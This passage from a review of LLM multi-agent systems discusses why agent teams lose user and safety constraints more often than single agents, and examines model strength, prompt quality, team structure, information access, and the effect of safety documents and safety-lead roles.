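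### Weak models, poor prompts or the team itself

A more capable model doesn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. On two of the three kinds of task, Shen and colleagues' results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the gap shrinks as models improve, but Srinivasan and colleagues found their largest sepsis gaps with newer models. The two groups organised their teams differently, so the figures don't form a trend. Both groups compared single agents and teams on the same model, so the teams' lower scores can't simply come from using a worse one.

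MAST doesn't compare most of its traces with a single agent's work on the same task, so some of the failures it records may also have occurred with a single agent. But Cemri and colleagues did show that design matters in ChatDev. Without changing the model, they raised the system's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points with clearer role instructions and by 15.6 with a revised workflow.

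Clearer instructions improved results, which shows that poor prompts cause some failures. Poor prompts are harder to rule out as a cause than weak models, because in a team with a coordinator, the model itself writes many of the prompts. An instruction that omits the nut allergy is a poor prompt, as is a subtask that omits the target for sepsis cases. Srinivasan and colleagues could reject a simpler version of this explanation, that teams just need more safety reminders. They included a single agent with extra safety instructions for comparison and found that reminding every coder or reviewer about safety wasn't enough.

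Team structure seems to matter less. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancy teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these. The gap isn't universal, however. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

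A team also differs from a single agent in what each agent can read. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most comparisons don't separate the effect of a team's organisation from the effect of its access to information. They kept the model, tools and prompt template the same and compared five ways of organising agents on 100 forecasting questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the sample was small. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

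When a team loses a constraint, it is hard to tell whether the cause is how the team is organised or what information the workers have, because the coordinator divides up the information when it divides up the work. Researchers could separate the two by giving every worker the full original request along with its subtask. If the workers then kept to the constraint as well as a single agent does, the cause would be the missing text. If they still ignored it, the cause would more likely be the narrowness of their subtasks.

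### Whether writing the constraint down helped

The safety document comes closest to that test, and it raised scores by an average of 15.2 points on the sepsis task and 5.3 on the news task. The effect varied widely between models. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview gained 53.5 points, while the other models gained between 5 and 16. On the news task, three models gained about 9 points, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing and Mythos Preview lost about 4.

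The document hardly changed how often agents tested the finished program or noticed that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own parts. The safety lead role instead gave one agent the job of looking at the whole program. This difference may be why the document and the safety lead together did better than either alone on both programming tasks. The combination also did best on consultancy proposals with Opus 4.1, where an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead.

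It's less clear why the document helped. The team couldn't meet both of its targets, so the manager may have used the document to say which one mattered more. That would have made an implicit priority explicit, as Agiollo and Omicini recommend. But writing the document may also have led the manager to write more careful subtasks, which could have helped even if no coder had opened the document. To find out, researchers could have the manager write it in every run but give it to the coders in only half.

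Paliskara and colleagues' group orders are a more direct comparison. Agents were far more likely to honour a user's request when it was in their context, but even then they often failed to.
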